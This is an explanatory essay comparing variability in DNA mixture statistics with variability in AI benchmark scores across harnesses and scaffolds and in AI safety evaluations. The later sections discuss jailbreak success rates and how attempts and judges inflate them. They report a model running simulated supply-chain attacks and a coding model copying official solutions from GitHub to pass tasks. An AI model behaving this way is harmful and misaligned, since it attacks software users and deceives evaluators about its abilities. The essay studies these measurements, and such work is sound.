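Hicklin and colleagues found no notable relationship between a laboratory's analytical threshold and its accuracy in counting contributors, even though thresholds ranged from 40 to 200 rfu among laboratories with a single default value. This may be partly because many laboratories also look at peaks below the threshold when they count.

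An estimate that is too high generally pushes LRs towards 1, as in the federal drug case, while one that is too low can exclude a true contributor. More than half of the laboratories (46 of 86) let analysts change the estimate after seeing the statistical results. This is sometimes sensible, because the results can show that the first estimate was implausible. But it also lets analysts pick the number that produces the LR they prefer, the same danger Kalafut and colleagues saw in trying several thresholds.

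### Choosing the hypotheses

Analysts often know that a particular person's DNA is in a sample. For instance, a victim's DNA is almost certain to be on the victim's own clothing. The analyst can then include that person under both hypotheses, which is called conditioning. This changes the hypotheses the program compares, and it can change the LR enormously.

Suppose a two-person mixture has alleles A, B, C and D at one locus, each with a frequency of 10%. The suspect has C and D. In this simplified example, peak heights carry no information and nothing drops out. Without conditioning, H1 requires an unknown person with A and B, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02. Under H2, two unknown people must have the four alleles between them. They can split them in six ways, each with probability 0.02 × 0.02, for a total of 0.0024. So

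LR = 0.02 / 0.0024 ≈ 8.3

Now suppose the analyst knows that the victim, who has A and B, is in the mixture. Under H1 the data are certain. Under H2 the unknown person must have C and D, with probability 0.02, so

LR = 1 / 0.02 = 50

Conditioning has made the LR six times as large at this locus. Over ten such loci the factor is 6¹⁰, or about 60 million.

Boodoosingh, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Inter-laboratory Probabilistic Genotyping Parameters*, show the effect in real data from a four-person mixture with only 0.1 ng of DNA. They calculated an LR of 0.65 for one true contributor when they treated the other three as unknown, and 11,400 when they conditioned on those three. They also ranked the contributor against a database of about 10,000 non-contributors plus the study's real donors. Conditioning moved the contributor from 68th place to first. It affected the LR more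 than anything else they tested.

### Where the wrong conclusions came from

The second part of DNAmix 2021 asked participants for conclusions about a person of interest. For some participants, this person had contributed to the mixture, and for others, the person had not. In *Inter‐laboratory variation in interpretations, comparisons, and statistical analyses of DNA mixtures*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues link most of the errors to small contributions, a close relative or a wrong count of contributors.

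False exclusions and indeterminate answers were much more common when the person had contributed less than 8% of the DNA, which in this study meant 25 picograms (pg, or thousandths of a nanogram) or less. A human cell contains 6 to 7 pg of DNA, so 25 pg is the amount in about four cells. Amplification then starts from roughly four copies of each allele, so drop-out is likely, and any peaks that appear may be no higher than a larger contributor's stutter.

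Whether a laboratory can detect such a person depends largely on its procedures. Hicklin and colleagues suggest that forensic scientists consider whether excluding a very small contributor should count as an error. They have a point, since a laboratory cannot find a person whose peaks all lie below its threshold. But "excluded" and "inconclusive" mean different things to a court. The only LRs in the study that very strongly supported a wrong conclusion were for real contributors with a small share of the DNA, so some laboratories went well beyond reporting an inconclusive result.

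Most of the false inclusions came from one test, in which the person of interest was a sibling of someone in the mixture. Full siblings inherit the same two alleles at about a quarter of their loci and share one at about half. Many of the absent sibling's alleles are therefore in the mixture, and the other contributors may supply several of the rest by coincidence. Under the usual H2, the DNA came from an unrelated stranger. An absent sibling can fit the data much better than a stranger would, and so get an LR above 1 even when the program works as intended. A more useful H2 in such a case would be that the DNA came from the person's sibling.

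Most false exclusions and false inclusions occurred when the analysis assumed the wrong number of contributors. If the number is one too low, the program has to attribute the missing person's peaks to someone else, and a real contributor may no longer fit. If it is one too high, the program can assign the extra person almost any genotype, including that of someone whose DNA isn't in the mixture.

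The study is more informative about false exclusions than about false inclusions, because for each mixture only one participant in eight was given the DNA profile of someone who had not contributed. The program may not have caused some of the few false inclusions. Hicklin and colleagues suggest that these came from analysts who reported an inclusion without calculating a statistic, or who did not condition on a known contributor.

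### What remains when the inputs are fixed

Other studies made some of these decisions for the participants. The strictest is *A collaborative study on the precision of the Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Riman, Bright and colleagues, 2024). NIST, the FBI and ESR (the New Zealand institute where STRmix originated) all used the same input files, software version and settings, so only the computers and the random numbers differed. The LRs still varied from run to run. The choice of computer had no effect, so the variation came from the random numbers.

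The chance variation comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that explores possible explanations of the data in a long series of random steps. It spends more steps on explanations that fit well, and a genotype's weight is the share of steps spent on it. Suppose a genotype's true weight is 1 in 100,000 and the program takes 500,000 steps. It should visit the genotype about five times, but one run might visit it twice and another nine times. If the suspect has this genotype, the LR at that locus differs by a factor of 4.5 between the runs. A genotype with a weight of one half gets around 250,000 visits in each run, so its estimated weight barely varies. Large differences between reruns are therefore most likely when the suspect's genotype fits poorly at some locus, or when two quite different explanations fit about equally well and the runs divide their steps between them unevenly.

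Cybergenetics claims that all laboratories get the same likelihood ratio (LR) from TrueAllele if they give it the same data. Even if that is true, it covers only the last step, the software's calculation. Repeating the laboratory work produces new data, and *Exploring sources of variation in analyzing complex forensic DNA samples* (2025) reports that five repeat analyses of one sample varied more than people commonly assume.

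Boodoosingh and colleagues also varied the settings. Eight laboratories each supplied about 20 mixtures of two to four people, together with their STRmix settings, and the researchers ran every mixture with each laboratory's settings. The laboratories used two different chemical kits, 28 or 29 rounds of copying, and thresholds from 40 to 200 rfu. They also told the program to expect different amounts of random variation in peak heights. The researchers kept the peaks, the number of contributors and the hypotheses the same for each comparison.

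| Mixture | Contributor | Lowest of eight LRs | Highest of eight LRs | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, 10:1:1, 1 ng | Largest | 1.5 × 10³⁰ | 1.9 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 |
| Three people, 10:1:1, 1 ng | One of the two smaller | 1.9 × 10¹² | 4.6 × 10¹⁴ | 240 |
| Three people, 10:5:1, 0.1 ng | Largest | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 1,100 |
| Three people, 10:5:1, 0.1 ng | Smallest | 75,000 | 6.2 million | 82 |
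| Three people, 3:2:1, 1 ng | One contributor | 6.6 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10²³ | 40 million |
| Four people, equal shares, 0.17 ng | One contributor | 0.17 | 0.51 | 3 |

The laboratories agreed very well on contributors whose peaks were higher than about 300 rfu. The mixture with a 40-million-fold difference had plenty of DNA, but the researchers singled it out as an outlier. Even its lowest LR is overwhelming, so a court would probably have heard the same conclusion from all eight laboratories.

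Some of the differences come from the peak-height settings. When a laboratory sets the program to allow for large random variation, more genotype combinations remain plausible, which usually weakens the evidence about a real contributor. The laboratory whose setting allowed the most variation most often had the lowest of the eight LRs.

In the last mixture in the table, all eight LRs for a real contributor were below 1, and hundreds of people in the database had higher LRs. The laboratory that supplied this mixture used a threshold of 200 rfu, and the other laboratories' settings could not recover the peaks it had already discarded. The eight LRs were close together, but all of them wrongly supported the conclusion that this person was not a contributor, so agreement between settings does not guarantee accuracy.

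The published version of the study, *An Inter-laboratory Comparison of Probabilistic Genotyping Parameters and Evaluation of Performance* (2024), concludes that STRmix is relatively unaffected by differences in settings. It reports that fewer than 0.05% of the LRs would lead to a different or misleading conclusion, as long as the LR is above 50. This conclusion relies on a generous definition of similarity. LRs count as similar if the real contributor's LR is higher than those of 99.9% of the population, even if they differ by a factor of a million. That is a reasonable way to test whether laboratories would identify the same person, but a poor way to test whether they would report the same strength of evidence. ESR and the creators of STRmix supported the project.

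When analysts also prepare the data themselves, the quality of the sample matters more. In *STRmix (TM) collaborative exercise on DNA mixture interpretation* (2019), 174 participants analysed two complex mixtures. For the weaker one, where the major contributors' peaks were around 200 rfu, five participants excluded the person of interest or called the comparison inconclusive, and the others reported LRs from 20,000 to 8 million. For the stronger one, with peaks around 2,000 rfu, LRs ranged only from 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁹. The differences came mostly from how many contributors participants assumed, followed by which loci they left out, how they processed the charts, and lastly random variation between runs.

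These designs suggest that fixing the inputs removes much of the disagreement on good samples but less on poor ones. The program gives nearly the same answer under any sensible settings when a strong chart leaves few plausible genotypes, but a weak chart leaves many, and their weights depend more on the settings and on chance. Studies that fix the inputs also miss the disagreements that arise when analysts read a weak chart themselves.

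Some of those disagreements may come from choices analysts make case by case rather than from fixed laboratory rules. In *Extending the discussion on inconsistency in forensic decisions and results*, Buckleton, Bright and colleagues (2024) re-examined an earlier interlaboratory trial and traced some of its differences to such choices.

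## Why do two harnesses give the same AI model different scores?

An AI evaluator who chooses a harness makes several decisions that can affect the result, as a DNA laboratory does when it chooses its settings. The evaluator often doesn't notice these decisions because they are built into the software.

### The MMLU dispute of 2023

In 2023, Hugging Face ran a public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, using a harness from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored much lower on MMLU there than in the LLaMA paper. Hugging Face investigated by running eight models through three implementations of the benchmark: the EleutherAI harness, Stanford's HELM, and the original code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU. LLaMA's developers had adapted the Berkeley code for their paper.

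| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by about seven points in two implementations and trailed it by four in the third. The EleutherAI harness lowered the scores of the strong models and raised those of the weakest, so harsher grading alone doesn't explain the difference. Falcon-7B's score rose from 0.254, about what guessing would give, to 0.350.

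The prompts differed slightly. For example, the EleutherAI harness left out the line that names the subject. The implementations differed more in how they obtained an answer from the model. The original code picks the most probable of the four letters, while HELM gives a point only if the model's next token is the correct letter. The EleutherAI harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, each consisting of the letter followed by the text of the option.

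The probability of a full answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1, so long answers are at a disadvantage. An evaluator can compensate by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities.

### One question, four results

Suppose the question is what mainly causes ocean tides, and the options are:

- A. Wind
- B. The gravitational pull of the Moon
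- C. The shaking of the seabed by earthquakes
- D. Rain

The correct answer is B. The probabilities in the table are invented. Each word counts as one token, and the calculation ignores punctuation.

| Option | Letter | Each word after the letter | Full answer | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.0353 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0349 | 0.66 |
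| D | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.015 | 0.12 |

Option B's full answer has a probability of 0.30 × 0.70⁶ ≈ 0.035. Dividing the logarithm of that probability by seven, the number of tokens, is equivalent to taking the seventh root of the probability, which gives 0.62.

Suppose also that the most probable next token is the word "The", with a probability of 0.40. The original code ignores that word, compares the four letters and picks B, so the model gets the point. HELM's rule takes "The" as the model's answer, so the model gets no point. Comparing full answers selects A, because "Wind" is short. Adjusting for length selects C, because its wording is easy to predict once the sentence has begun. The model's probabilities are the same in all four cases.

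Full-answer scoring therefore depends on both which option the model favours and how predictable each option's wording is. This may be why the strong models lost points. The weakest models may have gained points because they had learned something about the answers but could not connect it to a letter. Hugging Face did not test either explanation.

### How the harness was corrected

A contributor rewrote the MMLU part of the EleutherAI harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model on the leaderboard. This made the scores comparable with published ones, but it did not establish which rule was best. Hugging Face considered choosing the rule that gave the highest average score, which would have meant comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters. But it objected that this rule restricts the model to four valid answers and may help weak models too much.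 Companies that offer models only over the internet also don't always reveal the probabilities that the rule needs.

Small differences of this kind matter less for recent models on simple tests. In 2025, Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers, on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions and a true score of 77%, a single run has a standard error of 3 points, so a six-point range is unremarkable. Epoch AI saw similar variation even when it kept the implementation the same. It also found that developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores matched those of independent evaluators.

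### How a scaffold changes what an agent solves

An agent's score depends on many more decisions, because the scaffold acts at every step of a task. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, which ranged from clinical calculations to resolving an insurance denial in a web browser. They also built a simple scaffold whose mechanisms they could switch off one at a time.

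One mechanism was how the scaffold offered tools. Wang and colleagues hid the tools behind a search function to save space in the prompt. The models found the right tool and then tried to call it by name, but the scaffold accepted only calls made through a special command. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did this in 95 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations. Its score stayed the same, but it used three times as many tokens.

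Another was context handling, in which the scaffold summarises the older parts of a long conversation. When Wang and colleagues switched this off under an unusually tight context limit, 67 of 72 attempts at browser tasks exceeded the limit, and the success rate fell from 44% to about 5%. At the models' normal limits, the scaffolds summarised in only 2% to 5% of attempts, so context handling explains little of the difference between the products they compared.

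A scaffold also determines what happens when something goes wrong. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B on 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with three scaffolds. Claude Code hit its response length limit in 52 attempts and prompted the model to continue each time. OpenCode, an open-source coding scaffold, does not do this. 34 of its attempts ended with a cut-off response, and 33 of those failed. OpenCode solved 70% of the tasks, compared with 78% and 79% for the other two scaffolds. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, OpenCode's successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

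Some scaffolds keep a model working longer than others. When Wang and colleagues removed the planning tool from their scaffold, the model GPT-OSS-120B stopped after a median of 63 turns on browser tasks instead of 176.5, and its success rate fell from 18% to about zero.

Scores also depend on the time limit and on how the harness grades work that is unfinished when time runs out. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gave each attempt at a programming task 50 minutes and graded whatever repair was in place at the end. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 of 642 attempts, and 65 of those 78 still passed. Counting every timeout as a failure would have cut its score from 95% to 85%.

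The model may also be able to find the answer. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found that some versions of a coding benchmark left the official repair in the project's stored history. When they removed it, the score of Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 8 points. In an early round of Dan and colleagues' work, one model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it appeared to solve. Once the researchers blocked access to the site, the model solved only 237 of them.

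Several of these mechanisms affect whether the model gives an answer, rather than how good the answer is. In the two groups of tasks where Wang and colleagues could separate these effects, the share of attempts that ended with an answer differed by up to 54 points between scaffolds. On questions that the agent answered under every scaffold, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

A scaffold can do so much of a task that different models get nearly the same score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which an agent has to download trade records from an unreliable source. The scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. A Claude model and a Kimi model both scored 97.5, and a script with no AI model in it scored 96.8. The grading also rewarded well-formed reports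 even when their data were false. When the researchers left the scaffold's steps to the models and graded the data against ground truth, eight models that had looked alike got scores from 0 to 0.974.

### The largest gaps

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with one leaderboard's standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues take both figures from a page by Morph, a vendor of tools for coding agents. The six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other with the standard scaffold, so changing the scaffold made about twice as much difference as changing the model. This comparison somewhat understates how much the choice of model matters, because the top six models on any leaderboard tend to have similar scores.

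Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changes scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, and considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up the test. The largest gaps come from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for which Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) describe 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, according to Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a scaffold built for programming and 34% with the leaderboard's general-purpose one. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's scores differed by nearly 48 points.

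On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the CORE-Agent scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, which led the leaderboard's team to declare the benchmark solved. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues later corrected faulty tasks and tested newer models (*Life After Benchmark Saturation*, 2026). With Claude Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent did at least as well as Claude Code, scoring 100% against 92.3%. The percentages imply 39 tasks, so the difference is three tasks, and the two runs used different reasoning settings. With GPT-5.4, however, CORE-Agent trailed OpenAI's Codex by about 44 points.

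Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, avoided some of the problems of leaderboard data by fixing the design in advance. He ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, with three attempts at each question. The choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by as much as 28 points. This was the strongest of the three Claude models he tested, so large gaps are not confined to old or weak models.

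The most extreme example is OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. With the same model, its success rate on 350 programming tasks rose from 19.1% to 73.4% after Zheng and colleagues fully adapted it to the benchmark. In the current version of their paper, which averages three runs, the figures are 19.3% and 71.2%.

In the basic setup, the model had to write its repair as a patch, a strictly formatted list of the lines to change. One wrong line number can make a patch unusable, and 69% of the model's patches could not be applied. In the full setup, the model edited the files directly and the harness produced the patch. Of the patches that could be applied in the basic setup, 62% solved the task. If the rest had solved it at the same rate, the score would have been about 62% instead of 19%, so the format accounts for roughly 43 points of the 52-point difference.

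### Comparisons that found little difference

In one of the most careful tests on the other side, Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and repaired or removed 480 of them. They then ran three models on the 642 tasks they kept, using three scaffolds. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, has a single tool for running commands, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

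| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, and the model explained 2.7%. The interaction between them, which measures how much a scaffold's effect depends on the model, explained 0.4%. Task difficulty accounted for 32%, and the other 65% was variation between individual attempts.

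These shares are small partly because every attempt counts as either 0 or 1. The variance of such a result is p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate. If half the attempts succeed, the total variance is 0.25. Taking the square root of each share of that total gives a standard deviation in points:

scaffold: √(0.003 × 0.25) = 0.027, or about 3 points

model: √(0.027 × 0.25) = 0.082, or about 8 points

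So even 0.3% of the variance can correspond to a noticeable difference in scores. But the success rate in this study was about 94%, and at that rate the same calculation gives 1.3 points for the scaffold and 3.9 for the model. The figures of 3 and 8 points assume that the shares of variance would stay the same on harder tasks, which nobody has shown.

On the 51 hardest tasks in the set, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every scaffold, and Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45. Inkling solved 21 with Pi and 32 with OpenCode, a gap of 22 percentage points. A benchmark on which most models score above 95% has little room to show such differences.

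Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and tested whether switching scaffolds changed results more than rerunning the same setup did. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as a rerun. Switching models changed 26%. No scaffold consistently scored highest. On the larger set of 445 tasks, which four of the models attempted, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points.

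They found exceptions. OpenCode had an 8 to 9 point deficit with Qwen3.8-27B, but it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks. On the larger set that lead disappeared, and the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart.

An earlier test included Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the 36-point gap on CORE-Bench. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, usually runs them in simple scaffolds of its own. Critics suspected that this underestimated the models, since companies put so much work into products such as Claude Code. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these products with METR's scaffolds by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts.

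METR found no significant difference between its own scaffolds and Claude Code or Codex. When it resampled the data, Claude Code came out ahead for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex came out ahead for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. METR had an interest in defending its scaffolds, but it checked for faults that would have disadvantaged the products. It rescored correct answers that its software had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks, and it tried giving Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed the result. GPT-5 ended many Codex runs by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. METR suggests that the products may have no advantage because their makers designed them for work with a human.

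### Why the results conflict

Poor adaptation explains some of the largest gaps. OpenClaw is the clearest case, and it fits Wang and colleagues' finding that scaffolds differ most in whether they deliver an answer. The studies that found small differences took more care over such problems. Dan and colleagues, for example, repaired test environments where Pi or OpenCode would not install. Without those repairs, an installation fault would have looked like a weakness of the scaffold.

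What counts as poor adaptation is not always clear, though. OpenCode does not continue a response that gets cut off, and its users experience the same behavior. An evaluator who fixes this learns more about the model, but the results are less representative of the product.

Weaker models also seem to depend more on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, collects published SWE-bench results in which GPT-4o ranged from 23% to 39% across scaffolds and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 34% to 54%. The much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73% to 78%. Inkling, the weakest of the three models in Dan and colleagues' test, had by far the largest gap.

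Zheng and colleagues ran a more controlled test, with three models in seven scaffolds, three times each, for a total of 22,050 attempts. The weakest model, Qwen 3.6-flash, had a gap of 24.3 points between its best and worst scaffolds, while the other two each had a gap of 10.2 points. Those two averaged 69% and 77%, so the gap did not shrink steadily as models got stronger. Starace's 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 and the 44-point gap for GPT-5.4 on CORE-Bench don't fit the pattern of stronger models having smaller gaps. Strong models may therefore have small gaps mainly on benchmarks that they have nearly mastered.

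Specialised scaffolds are another possible reason. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data for 18 models and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did, after allowing for cost and for differences between benchmarks. In the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy as a general one for about a hundredth of the price.

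They warn that most of these comparisons use the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold as the baseline, and that the specialised scaffolds may be too closely fitted to their benchmarks to work well elsewhere. Allowing for cost probably also reduces the apparent effect of models, since stronger models usually cost more. The result is good evidence that this general-purpose scaffold was a poor choice for some benchmarks, but weaker evidence about scaffolds in general.

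A scaffold can also suit a particular model. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be training Claude and developing Claude Code to work well together, though they cannot show that it has. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on one scaffold's records lost up to 29 points when moved to another scaffold. Their own results suggest a much smaller effect for Claude. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On the larger set, any lead for Claude Code was probably between 0 and 4 points.

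Finally, people tend to quote the largest gap they can find. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good scaffolds on 50 tasks with 20 models. If 13% of outcomes change by chance, as in Liu and Han's reruns on hard tasks, the difference for a typical model has a standard deviation of about 5 points. The largest of the 20 differences will usually be around 11 points, so a gap of "up to 11 points" on a small benchmark is weak evidence by itself that one scaffold is better. Chance cannot plausibly explain gaps of 34 or 48 points, but those gaps are still unrepresentative if they come from the few models that changed the most.

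### Do models or scaffolds matter more?

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the choice of scaffold often matters more than the choice among the best models. A model receives only the information the scaffold gives it, and can recover from an error only if the scaffold reports the error. They tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. Changing the scaffold changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold changed the score by only 2.5 to 5 points.

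Zhang and colleagues and Dan and colleagues report different quantities, which is why their results look incompatible. Dan and colleagues' 0.3% is a share of the variation between individual attempts, most of which comes from task difficulty and chance, whereas Zhang and colleagues compare average scores. To make four studies roughly comparable, the table shows how much of the variation between average scores comes from each source. Wang and colleagues report their figures directly, and the others are calculated from published scores and variance shares.

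| Study | Models × scaffolds | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 3 × 7 | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 × 5 | 58% | 12% | 12% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 3% | 88% | 9% |

(Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining 18% to differences between reruns. The other studies' figures don't separate this out.)

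Zhang and colleagues' result is the exception on this scale, largely because of the models and scaffolds they chose. They picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and built the scaffolds to differ as much as possible in the features that interested them. The simplest scaffold could not shorten the conversation, retry a failed step or check the result, while the most elaborate could do all three. The test shows that these features can add around ten points to a strong model's score. It is weak evidence of how much finished products differ, because most products already include some of these features.

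In Zheng and colleagues' data, such percentages depend strongly on which models and scaffolds the researchers include. Leaving out Qwen 3.6-flash, the weakest model, raises the scaffold's share from 18% to 34%, even though the other scores stay the same. Leaving out the two lowest-scoring scaffolds, GenericAgent and a modified version of it, has the opposite effect, reducing the gaps within a model from 10.2, 24.3 and 10.2 points to 4.4, 10.3 and 5.6.

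Whether the model or the scaffold matters more therefore depends on which models and scaffolds are compared. When the models differ greatly in strength, the model usually matters more, at least if the scaffolds are finished products that work properly with the benchmark. Comparisons between leading models are much more sensitive to the scaffold because their scores are so close. The six on the SWE-bench Pro leaderboard were within 4.9 points of each other, and Liu and Han could rule out scaffold effects larger than 5 points in only eight of their twelve comparisons on the larger task set. A scaffold effect too small for most studies to detect could still change how such models rank.

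## Why do safety evaluations of the same model disagree?

Many safety evaluations try to get a model to do things it should refuse to do. They report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. Others test whether a model is capable of something dangerous. The scaffold can change the results of both kinds, as it can on any benchmark. Safety results also depend on what the evaluator counts as harm, which requests the test contains, how many attempts it allows and who judges the responses.

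Safety results for the same model can look very different, as they do for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found it better at staying within its authorised scope. But in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, it attacked simulated open-source software projects in 29.2% of simulations (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). These results are compatible because a model can refuse most requests and improve on its predecessor, yet still attack in many scenarios of a different kind.

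Developers have no common protocol that would make their safety results comparable. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) found that organisations use different judges, allow different numbers of attempts and make different assumptions about the attacker.

### Which requests, and what counts as harm?

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, ran into the problem of definitions when it collected published jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not always reproduce the published success rates. Depending on the study, a jailbreak had succeeded if the model did not explicitly refuse, if it made a real attempt to answer, or if its answer actually served the harmful purpose. A rambling reply with no useful content succeeds by the first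 definition and fails by the third. (The models had also changed, and some attacks work mainly on the models for which their inventors designed them.)

MLCommons scores each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. One measures whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the other whether it helps someone carry it out. In most categories of harm, a 2 on either scale is a violation, so a response that condemns a crime but gives usable instructions is still a violation. When nine people independently labelled 40 responses, they agreed more on whether a response was a violation (a reliability score of 0.88) than on the two scales behind that verdict (0.54 and 0.63).

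The requests may not be harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a study by Chu and colleagues. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of these prompts succeeded without a jailbreak. This makes the models look unsafe, but one prompt is a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were clearly harmless. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

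MLCommons chose its prompts more carefully, screening about 12,000 on a dozen models and keeping only those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. Among these, it preferred prompts that most models handled safely, and two reviewers then picked 24 for each of 11 categories. This selection leaves room for an attack to increase unsafe responses, but it also means the resulting rates don't estimate how often ordinary users receive harmful answers.

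### How many attempts?

Despite its name, the attack success rate is usually the share of *requests* for which at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt at a request independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 1%, this comes to 1% for one attempt, 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392.

The last number comes from a real comparison. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for an established attack. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new attack had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while the established attack had one. They also sent Chu and colleagues' prompts to one model 50 times each without any jailbreak, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had scored 88%, though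 with a different judge.

Two models with the same one-attempt rate can have very different rates when each request is repeated. Suppose one model always complies with 20% of requests and never with the rest, while another has a one in five chance of complying with any request on each attempt. Both have a one-attempt rate of 20%. After 50 attempts at each request, the first model will have complied at least once with 20% of requests, and the second with practically 100%.

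The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more effective. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on the same model under their original settings. One attack could generate up to 25 responses per request and succeeded on 64% of requests, while the other generated one and succeeded on 32%. When both were allowed up to five responses, the first attack's success rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%. The new limit also forced the first attack to use one line of search instead of five, so the number of responses may not explain the entire reversal.

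An evaluator has to choose the number of attempts to fit the threat. A one-attempt rate applies to a user who asks once, but a determined attacker can keep asking.

### How a judge's errors change the rate

Even if evaluators agree on the definition of harm, the requests and the number of attempts, the judge makes mistakes. Its true-positive rate is the share of harmful responses that it flags as harmful. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags. With one response per request, the expected result is

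observed rate = true-positive rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally safe. Half of each system's responses are harmful, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from either one. The observed rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. The error rates behind these figures work out to 0.76 and 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. In a sample of 100 responses from each, that means:

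| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 8 | 15 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Observed rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The problem arises even though the same judge scored both systems, because a judge's error rates depend on the responses it scores, and each model has its own style. Andriushchenko and colleagues, cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, found that their judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. Judges may also make more errors on longer responses, and some rate text from their own model more favourably.

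If the evaluator knows the error rates for each system, the formula can be turned around:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

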